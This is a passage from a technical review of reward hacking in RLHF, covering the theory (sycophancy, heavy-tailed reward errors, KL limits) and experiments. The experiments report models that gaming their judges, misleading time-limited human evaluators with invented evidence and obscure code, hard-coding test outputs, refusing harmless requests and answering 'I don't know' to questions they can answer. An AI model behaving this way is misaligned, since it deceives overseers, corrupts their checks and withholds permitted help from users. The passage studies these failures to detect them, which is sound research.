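Counting how often agreement wins isn't a safe substitute for the statistic. Suppose 80% of the agreeing responses are tactful and beat any correction 75% of the time, while the other 20% are crude flattery and win only once in 200 comparisons. Agreement wins 60% of the mixed pairs, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.18 because the crude responses have such low odds. The reward model therefore scores agreement lower than correction on average.

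Even so, that average predicts only the effect of weak pressure. As η grows, training removes the crude flattery and keeps the tactful agreement, which has a higher reward than any correction. In this example, agreement dips very slightly, rises above its starting rate of 30% at about η = 0.06, and reaches 51% by η = 1.

A real reward model also won't fit the comparisons exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that a positive statistic still guarantees a positive reward gap if it is large enough compared with the fitting error. If ε is the average error in the predicted preference probabilities on mixed pairs, and all of those probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the reward gap is at least

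statistic − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

If probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and the average error is 0.05, the statistic would have to exceed 0.56 to guarantee that the fitted reward favours agreement. That corresponds to a steady preference for agreement of about 64%. Below this threshold, the fitted reward can favour correction even when the statistic is positive, as in a constructed case with four responses where the statistic is 0.32.

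Annotators might favour agreement because it feels more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person may hold the misconception. In either case, the bias is in the data, and a method that preserves the model's existing abilities does not remove it. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would offset the bias during training.

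### Why a test at low pressure can mislead

At low pressure, the direction of change depends on average rewards, but at high pressure, exp(η r) grows so quickly with the reward that a few responses with very high rewards can outweigh all the others.

Shapira and colleagues give an example in which agreement has a slightly higher average reward but a small number of corrections score extremely well. Agreement rises at first, and then falls as those corrections take over. The mirror image is more worrying. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing responses earn 0 and the remaining 1% earn 5. The reward model favours correction by 0.95 units on average. Starting from 30% agreement,

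- at η = 0.5, agreement falls to 22%;
- at η = 1, it is back up to 28%;
- at η = 2, it reaches 93%.

A developer who tried η = 0.5 and tested for sycophancy directly would conclude that the reward was making the model more candid. That would be correct at this setting but badly wrong if the reward were pushed four times as hard, even though benchmark accuracy could stay at 70% throughout.

Spotting this in advance requires information about the top of the reward distribution. A random sample of a hundred agreeing responses would contain one of the high-scoring ones on average, and none about 37% of the time. Best-of-N selection with a large N is an easy way to look for them, because it picks out the highest-scoring responses.

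### When reward errors have heavy tails

Extreme rewards also matter for the KL penalty itself. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as

U = V + X,

where V is the true objective and X is the error. They ask whether a small KL divergence ensures that a high U comes with a high V. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

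The answer depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t increases, so that exp(at) × P(X > t) grows without limit for every positive a. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite average, there are models with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

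The proof works by making very high rewards slightly less rare. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. The reference model then produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion responses. If a new model does so in 1% of its responses, the average error rises by about 15, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.15 nats. If the new model instead produces errors above a million in one response out of 100,000, the average error still rises by about 15, but the KL is only 0.0003 nats. As the errors get larger and proportionally rarer, the KL shrinks towards zero while the rise in reward stays the same.

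The model's other responses hardly change, so if the true objective is light-tailed, its average stays close to the reference model's. The proxy reward can then grow without limit while the true objective ends up no better than it was under the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

With light tails, the same trick requires a large KL divergence. If the chance of an error above t falls as exp(−t), raising the average error by 15 takes at least 12 nats, however the model does it. More generally, when the tails are light, a limit on KL also limits how far the average error can move.

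The theorem requires few assumptions. The reward must depend only on the finished response, as it does in RLHF, but the error and the true objective need not be independent. A language model with a length limit has only finitely many possible responses, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but they can behave that way over the range that matters.

The more important limitation is that the theorem proves only that such models exist, not that training produces them. With a heavy-tailed reward, Z(x) is infinite, so the formula for the ideal trained model breaks down and the penalised objective has no finite maximum. The outcome then depends on the path training takes. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL both grow, in which case the true objective might still improve.

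They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly bell-shaped scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about catastrophic Goodhart in those models, although the search covered a minute fraction of the possible strings.

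In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more severely. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average of p/p₀ over the trained model's responses. It is about 11.5 and 18.4 nats for the two models in the example above. The divergence now rises as the errors become more extreme, and Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting it keeps the reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards.

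### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues find that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true objective, reducing the penalty makes the true objective grow without limit, provided it has no upper bound. The formula for the trained model contains the weight exp(η(V + X)), which is the product of exp(ηV) and exp(ηX). If V and X are independent, the factor for X cancels out of the distribution of V after training. V is then distributed as if developers had rewarded it directly, so more pressure can only help.

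This is the most favourable theoretical result for pushing a reward harder, but sycophancy violates its central assumption. In the worked example, suppose a correction has a true value of 1, an agreeing response has a true value of 0, and the reward model overrates agreement by 2. The proxy rewards are then 1 and 2, the same one-unit gap as before. The errors are bounded, so their tails are very light. But they occur on the responses with low true value, and the average true value on these prompts falls from 0.70 to 0.04 at η = 4.

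Requiring the error to average zero at every level of quality doesn't help either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V follows a standard bell curve. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high proxy rewards then come almost entirely from responses of middling quality that happen to have large errors, so selecting for ever higher proxy reward never pushes the true objective much beyond 1. (They give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1.)

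Kwa and colleagues expect errors and true quality to be linked in practice. They suggest this link explains why other researchers have seen true performance fall under heavy optimisation even though open reward models look light-tailed.

### When flat scores do limit hacking

Benchmark scores can help detect reward hacking when the benchmark includes the prompts on which the reward is flawed. Shapira and colleagues use a question set that pairs a neutral version of each question with one in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and that has an answer key for both. A model that becomes more sycophantic will lose points on the second version.

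If only 2% of a benchmark's questions state a false belief, the rise in agreement from 30% to 96% lowers the overall score by about 1.3 points. That is less than the standard deviation from sampling error, which is about 1.4 points on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Reporting the false-belief questions separately makes the change much easier to detect. With 200 of them, even the rise from 30% to 54% is about five times the standard error. But separate reporting reveals only the weaknesses that somebody thought to test for.

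Benchmark scores also limit hacking when the exploit makes answers wrong. Suppose a reward model favours repetitive text, and repetition always spoils the answer to a benchmark question. The share of benchmark responses with the exploit then can't exceed the share of wrong answers, which is 3% for a model that scores 97% and 30% for one that scores 70%. The second model could reach that 30% with no change in its score if exploits replaced its ordinary mistakes, so high accuracy is more informative here than unchanged accuracy. Extending the limit to other prompts requires assuming that the model doesn't keep the exploit for situations the benchmark leaves out.

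The remaining case is a small KL divergence on every prompt. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that for any behaviour on a given prompt,

|rate after − rate before| ≤ √(KL / 2).

If the KL divergence on a prompt is below 0.005 nats, the probability of any behaviour on that prompt can't change by more than 5 percentage points. This limit applies to both sycophancy and accuracy, so a model that meets the condition on every prompt will keep its capabilities and can't become much more sycophantic.

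Unchanged accuracy does not imply a small KL. The inequality can be rearranged as KL ≥ 2 × (change in rate)², so a ten-point fall in accuracy on a prompt would imply a KL of at least 0.02 nats on that prompt. If accuracy doesn't change, the inequality implies only that KL is at least zero, which is true of any two models.

The standard objective, as Liu and colleagues write it, penalises KL averaged over prompts, so developers usually have weaker control than a limit on each prompt would give. A group of prompts with share w of the total can have a KL of up to the average divided by w. In the worked example, the average at η = 4 is 0.02 nats, but all of the change falls on 2% of the prompts, where KL is 1 nat. The inequality allows a change of 71 points on those prompts, and agreement actually rises by 66. If KL were 0.02 nats on every prompt, no behaviour could change by more than 10 points.

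The gap is just as clear at low pressure. At η = 1, agreement on the false-belief prompts rises by 24 points, while a KL of 0.002 nats on every prompt would permit a change of only about 3.5. To guarantee from the average KL alone that agreement on those prompts changes by no more than 5 points, a developer would have to keep the average below 0.0001 nats. Measuring KL separately on prompts where users state false beliefs would be much more practical.

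Whether KL is measured per token or per response also matters. A response's KL is the sum of its tokens' contributions, so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats over 200 tokens. At 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality sets no limit, because it allows a change of up to 100 points.

Even a small KL divergence on every prompt limits only how often a behaviour occurs. In the heavy-tailed example, the exploit appeared in one response out of 100,000 and still raised the average reward by 15. If a rare response can cause harm as extreme as its reward, a developer also needs to limit how severe that harm can be.

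## Experiments that check rewarded answers against known right answers

The calculations so far took the errors in the reward as given. On tasks with known right answers, researchers can measure them, because an answer key shows how many answers are right regardless of how many the reward model or a person accepts. If c is the share of answers that are right, then

approval = c × T + (1 − c) × F,

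where T is the share of right answers that an evaluator approves. F, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator approves. If approval rises while c stays the same, the model has become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

### People with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared whether answers were correct with whether people with limited time approved of them. The proxy reward was an automatic score meant to imitate such people.

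The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the right answers. For each question, the model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on arguments written by people, then trained it with PPO in two runs. One used a task-specific reward model, trained on human judgments of arguments about such questions. The other used a general reward model, trained on votes from ChatbotArena, a site where users compare replies from two models.

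In the second task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. Because there were too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, the researchers based the proxy reward on how they observed people checking programs. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 for a program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

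For the main study, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing site, to judge answers about a passage, and 10 engineering and computer science students with Python experience to judge programs. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each group judged answers that the models gave to 250 questions before and after reward training, without knowing which model had written them. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident it was correct, and evaluators earned a bonus for correct verdicts.

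| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points on questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programs. These rates cover only questions the model got wrong before and after training, so the increases don't reflect a shift towards harder mistakes.

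With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up being wrong more often than a coin toss would be. Their error rate rose by 15.6 points, but their approval rate rose by only 6.0. Because the model's accuracy stayed flat, both rates would have risen equally if the only change had been more approvals of wrong answers. The evaluators must therefore also have rejected more right answers than before.

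The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. The readers used their full three minutes for both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two question settings and for 90% of the programmers. The statistical evidence is weaker for programs (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each question setting) because there were only ten programmers.

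### How wrong answers became convincing

Before reward training, the model often undermined its own wrong answers. It might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, or invent a quotation that had nothing to do with the question. After training, it argued consistently for one option, and its invented evidence was more relevant. In one case it made up a passage full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. It also picked out real sentences that seemed to support the wrong answer.

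The wrong programs changed in a similar way. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found them harder to read and relied on tests instead. They also contained fewer of the obvious slips that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's own tests. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of them, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

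Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the reward-trained model.

### Training on correctness itself

In a control run, Wen and colleagues replaced the proxy reward with one given only for choosing the right answer or passing all the tests. Evaluators then judged a random 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose this time, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had under the proxy rewards. This suggests that the extra persuasiveness came from what the proxy rewarded rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

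The control is cleaner for programs than for questions. On questions, the reward covered only the choice of answer, so the model had no reason to improve its arguments. Many evaluators found its arguments unconvincing and chose "not sure", which counts as withholding approval. The lower false positive rate may therefore reflect poor arguments as much as honest ones. On programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

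### Objections to the question results

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report problems they found in this work's code while trying to extend it. The code had the reward model score arguments about a story without giving it the story, so it could reward plausibility but could not check correctness. The code also cut the language model's input to a few hundred tokens. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it judged that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question.

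They reran the original code with the general reward and saw the same pattern in training, with the proxy reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. In the original experiment, accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, and guessing would score 50% because the questions had two options. A model that is guessing has no ability on the task to lose, so the nearly flat accuracy is not evidence that the model retained a capability.

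Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to Llama-3.1-8B, and had the language model give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward increased. This supports pushing a reward harder when the grader has the relevant evidence. However, the set-up was stricter than just supplying the story, because the reward model's instructions also covered which quotations matched the story exactly, so inventing evidence no longer earned reward.

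They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but one of their runs suggests it had another cause too. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell. The newer model or the new prompts must have made some difference, but they didn't test the two separately. They also define reward hacking as a rise in proxy reward with a fall in accuracy, whereas Wen and colleagues claim only that approval rose without a matching gain in accuracy. Nobody repeated the human study on the new models, so we don't know whether those models' arguments would have misled people.

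Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They say that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, and that they never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They argue that a reward model without the passage reasonably represents people who lack time to check a long article, and that many developers with limited computing power also shorten their inputs.

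The reply is only partly convincing. The human readers in the study had the passage in front of them, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. Chandna and colleagues also point out that judges in the earlier studies this design is based on had help, such as a tool for verifying quotations, and that the original paper mentions neither restriction. But the control run raised accuracy, so if it used the same shortened passages, the model could learn something from them when the reward favoured right answers.

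The evaluators' verdicts still stand, but the question experiments now support the narrower conclusion that when a model usually can't find the answer and its grader can't check it, the model may learn to argue persuasively for whatever answer it picks. The experiments don't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

The programming result is better supported. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem statements, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code. But the critics write in the forum version that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. They also measured the model's accuracy before reward training at 35%, so it had some ability that training could have reduced. The model kept that ability after training, but evaluators became much more likely to approve its wrong programs.

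This is evidence against treating steady performance as a sign that it is safe to push the reward harder. It does not fully test the rule, because Wen and colleagues did not use a capability-preserving optimiser, run a broad set of benchmarks or compare levels of optimisation pressure.

### Model judges and school arithmetic

Developers often use a language model as the judge instead of people. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, against a range of such judges. Each judge was given the problem and the proposed solution but not the answer key, and the reward rose with the judge's confidence that the final answer was correct. Wang trained the models without a KL penalty, using GRPO, which samples several solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

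The table compares the start of training with step 150. Accuracy and acceptance were measured on 200 held-out problems. The last column covers wrong answers to training problems, and its later figure is an average over steps 101 to 150.

| Trained model | Judge | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
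| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 36% → 78% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |

With the weakest judge, accuracy collapsed, so a developer tracking it would have seen the problem. This supports using benchmarks as an alarm. With the 7B judge, tracking accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The larger model got 61% of the held-out problems right both before and after training, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 66% to 78%. By the end, at least 17% of its answers were therefore both wrong and accepted. In one answer that the 7B judge accepted, the model set up the problem correctly, reached 5 + 8 + 28, and gave the total as 31.

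Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger model gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the same training method could improve it when the reward was correct. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even with the answer key, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge can't be attributed to the judge.

Rising accuracy during training was also a misleading sign of learning. With the 7B judge, accuracy on the solutions that the larger model sampled during training rose from 50% to 72%. Wang checked several runs at step 50 and found that this kind of rise came mostly from the model giving its preferred answer more consistently. In the run with the 3B judge, accuracy on held-out problems rose by 23 points when answers were sampled randomly, but only by 3.5 points, which was within the margin of error, for the model's preferred answers.

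These are small models with one narrow skill. The grading program also misread some answers. In a check of 300 answers that it had marked wrong but judges had accepted, 17 were correct, 12 of them from the larger model's runs with the 7B judge. These errors may account for part of the rise in the last row, though the held-out acceptance figures show the same trend.

### Knowledge kept but withheld

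A model can also earn more proxy reward by declining to answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured this in 814 training runs, separating the questions a model can answer correctly from those it does answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a KL penalty, to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

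The main judge, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted so many wrong answers at its default threshold that the trained models never learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance made it stricter. At the strictest setting, an answer needed a score above 0.98, and the judge accepted 35% of the untrained model's answers. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer only a 0.96 chance of being correct.

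Among its 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of questions about the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, while still answering nearly all questions about present-day capitals. It still had the knowledge, since it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had been refusing when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". When Llama was forced to answer all the new questions, its accuracy was only 1.8 points lower than before training.

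To test the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts at a more lenient setting, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only the twelve verdicts on former states. Accepting all twelve led Llama to refuse 5% of the unseen questions about former states' capitals. Rejecting all twelve led it to refuse 90% of them, even though it abstained on only 6–8% of questions overall.

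With the real judge at that same leniency, Llama lost 42% of these capitals. But its true reward, recomputed with the right answers on a scale of 0 to 100, was nearly as high as at the default threshold, and Llama gave a third as many wrong answers. Someone with an answer key who looked only at the average would probably have preferred this version. The losses were concentrated in one small group of questions, as in the worked example about false beliefs.

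The experiment shows that a model's behaviour can change in a large, unwanted way even when its knowledge is intact and training includes a KL penalty. A better judge prevented this change. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, neither trained model refused to name any of the former-state capitals it had known. The experiment varies the strictness of the judge rather than the optimisation pressure, so it doesn't show how the problem grows as training pushes harder.

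### Images and a model as the oracle

Many tasks have no simple answer key, so researchers compare the proxy with a stronger judge that they keep out of training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take both images and text, with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. For each image and request, the model had to either help or refuse.

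The oracle was Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model of the same family. It saw the image, the request, a risk label and a reference response, and produced several measures:

- The hacking rate is the share of the trained model's responses that the oracle classed as reward hacking, such as needless refusals and generic replies.
- The reward-oracle gap is the average change in the oracle's quality score, from 0 to 10, compared with the model before reinforcement learning. A negative gap means that quality fell.
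- The worse rate is the share of responses that scored lower than the earlier model's response to the same request.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the hacking rate among responses to which the proxy gave a higher reward than it gave the earlier model's response.

Yao and colleagues compared three rewards. The outcome-only reward checked little more than whether the model had refused. The answer-aware reward also counted how many words the response shared with a reference answer. A third reward added points for mentioning objects in the image and deducted them for unsupported words. All three are hand-written scoring rules rather than reward models fitted to preferences. The hacking rates below are for requests with clear risk labels.

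| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | With image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

In the 2B model with the outcome-only reward, the proxy rose while the oracle's quality score fell by 0.98 points. The scoring rules help explain why. The model gained 3 points for refusing a risky request and lost 3 for answering it. It gained 1.5 points for answering a harmless request and lost 1.5 for refusing it. Refusing therefore had the higher expected score whenever the chance of risk was above one in three. About 36% of the training requests were risky, so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would score best by refusing everything. The outcome-only reward also didn't measure the quality of answers to harmless requests.

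Larger models hacked less, which somewhat supports the view that capability protects against hacking. But even at 32B, the outcome-only reward made 54.9% of responses worse and lowered average quality by 0.64. With the answer-aware reward, average quality rose at every size, although 26.4% of the 32B model's responses still got worse. Adding image keywords raised the hacking rate at every size, probably because a model could earn points by naming objects without using them in its answer.

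The 42.6% figure may include failures that existed before reinforcement learning, because the oracle counts any needless refusal or generic reply, whatever caused it. Yao and colleagues use the newly rewarded failure rate to argue that training created these failures. In several settings this rate was higher than the overall hacking rate, which shows that the reward gains were concentrated on bad responses, but not that the earlier model's responses to those requests were any better. The fall in quality scores is more direct evidence that training did harm.

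The oracle is also a language model, from the same family as the models it judged, so it may miss some of the same errors they do. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that its biases may affect their rates. The oracle's judgments are still based on much more information than the outcome-only reward, which didn't use the image.

A second task, answering questions about charts, comes closer to testing the inference. Yao and colleagues rewarded a 2B model only for the format of its responses. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value and accuracy rose to 1.1 times, while the oracle's quality score fell. Tracking accuracy would not have revealed that decline to a developer.

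The same split appears in text-only training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a 2026 study, describes models trained against small judges and then scored by gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model. Every model eventually earned very high rewards from its own judge. When that judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, the scores from gpt-oss-120b fell to a very low level. With judges that reasoned first, those scores peaked higher and declined less, but they still declined.

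### General benchmarks and reference answers

Few of these experiments test ability broadly, but Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) did so in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They compared standard iterative RLHF, which alternates between updating the reward model and the language model, with two variants designed to stop the language model from exploiting that process. All three scored close to 49% on the MMLU knowledge test and differed little on a set of science questions.

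Gauthier and colleagues ran these tests to check that their better-aligned variants had not lost general ability, and the results suggest they had not. The results also mean that a developer could not have used MMLU to tell the variants from the standard method. Because the methods differ in their training objectives rather than in how hard they push one reward, the comparison tells us more about what benchmarks can detect than about how hard a developer can safely push.

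Reward training appears to have worked as intended in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to improve a model's recall of facts, with a judge that could see the reference answer. The researchers compared several judges with human annotators on 100 responses from before training and 100 from after it. The judges rejected some right answers but accepted none that the annotators considered wrong at either stage, so false acceptances are unlikely to explain the model's gains.

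Only wrong answers can produce a false acceptance, so the count of zero is less precise than a sample of 100 responses would suggest. If half of the 100 responses after training were wrong, seeing no false acceptances would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 6%. But the result agrees with that of Yue and Vance, who also trained models with a judge that could see the reference answer. Those models kept answering the questions about former states, and their true reward was higher than before training.

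## Whether restraints on drift also limit reward hacking

If drift from the reference model causes both forgetting and reward hacking, a method that prevents one should also limit the other. Testing this requires tracking the true objective throughout training with a measure that is never used in training.

### A reward model standing in for people

Asking people to judge responses at every stage of training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with six billion parameters and treated its score as the true objective. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the results. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n selection,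 and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d = √KL as the distance from the starting model, two simple curves fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The starting model has R = 0. The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score improves with distance, and β describes how quickly that improvement diminishes. This β is unrelated to the β in DPO. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

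Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different faults in the proxy. Noise in the proxy's scores makes some responses score high by chance, and selecting those responses lowers α relative to the slope of the proxy score. They attribute β mostly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. In the reinforcement learning runs, larger proxies had a smaller β and almost the same α, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

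The best-of-n curve also predicted results outside the range used to choose its form. The form was chosen using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL, and the predictions held up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

None of these runs had a KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the language model got more proxy reward at any given KL, but its gold score at that KL stayed the same. The penalty made training settle at a lower KL on the same gold-score curve, much as stopping early would.

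The penalised model reaches a given proxy reward at a smaller KL than the unpenalised model, so its gold score at that reward is lower if gold score is still rising with KL, and higher only once gold score is falling. This evidence suggests that the penalty can keep a developer from optimising the reward too far, but doesn't make the reward any safer to pursue.

A larger, more capable language model exploited the proxy reward about as much as a smaller one. The 6B model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2B model and gained less from training, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

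This result is from 2022 and is based on GPT-3 models. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding about the penalty may be particularly sensitive to training settings. They also point out that the gold model only approximates human judgment, so their curves don't account for any errors it makes.

### Later methods and models

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of restraint, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. The trained models' win rate rose and then fell as KL increased, and under weak restraint it often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement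 learning curve from 2022 fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

IPO kept the models closer to the reference model at the same setting, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. Penalising length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. Unexpectedly, response length explained more of the variation in the implicit reward under tight restraint. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little room to change relies more on simple features. If so, a strong restraint could leave the simplest exploit in place while hindering improvements that are harder to learn.

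Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) challenge the 2022 result more directly in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also used a gold reward model to check summaries, but they periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model. These resets let the model drift much further in total. Pythia 1B beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty. With resets, Qwen2.5-0.5B's win rate rose from 54.1% to 70.2%, while Qwen2.5-1.5B's stayed at about 82%.

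In theory, training with i reset periods has the same ideal solution as dividing the penalty by i, but no fixed penalty on Pythia 1B matched the gold score reached with resets, even at the same total KL. The gold score therefore depends on how the model is trained as well as how far it drifts, and a method that allowed more drift produced the better model.

Ackermann and colleagues explain this by how sharply the reward falls when the model changes slightly. An exploit often depends on details, such as odd formatting, so a small change to the model can remove the reward. The reward for real quality should be less fragile. Their method, gradient regularisation, penalises the squared size of the training gradient. This steers the model away from solutions whose reward is easily lost, without keeping it near the reference model. Their proof assumes continuous actions rather than text, and they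 acknowledge that the method could favour an exploit whose reward survives small changes to the model.

### KL penalties under right and wrong rewards

A KL penalty discourages good and bad changes alike. Training with a sound reward and with a weak one can show whether the penalty blocks exploits in particular or change in general. Ackermann and colleagues did this on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. For the sound reward, a program checked the answer and its format. For the weak one, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was given the correct answer and rated each solution from 1 to 5. They measured accuracy on test problems. Before training, the smaller of the two models they trained scored 3.0% and the larger 37.5%.

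| Reward | Trained model | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Small judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points with the checking program, but it kept the larger model from collapsing with the judge. Models trained without the penalty learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the right answer. Access to the answer protected training in *Beyond Reasoning* and in Yue and Vance's experiments, but evidently it isn't enough when the judge is this weak.

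The penalty clearly limited the damage. Accuracy collapsed without it, and anyone tracking accuracy would have noticed. But we can't tell from the final scores whether the penalty prevented the hacking or postponed it. Without the penalty, the smaller model's accuracy peaked early, so stopping that run at its peak might also have saved some of the accuracy.

### Restraints compared on sycophancy and code

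Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured useful performance and hacking separately, which makes their comparison especially relevant. Their sycophancy rate reflects how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. For code, GPT-4 counted the programs that gamed visible tests, for example by hard-coding the expected output, and separate hidden tests measured how many problems the model solved. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

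| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
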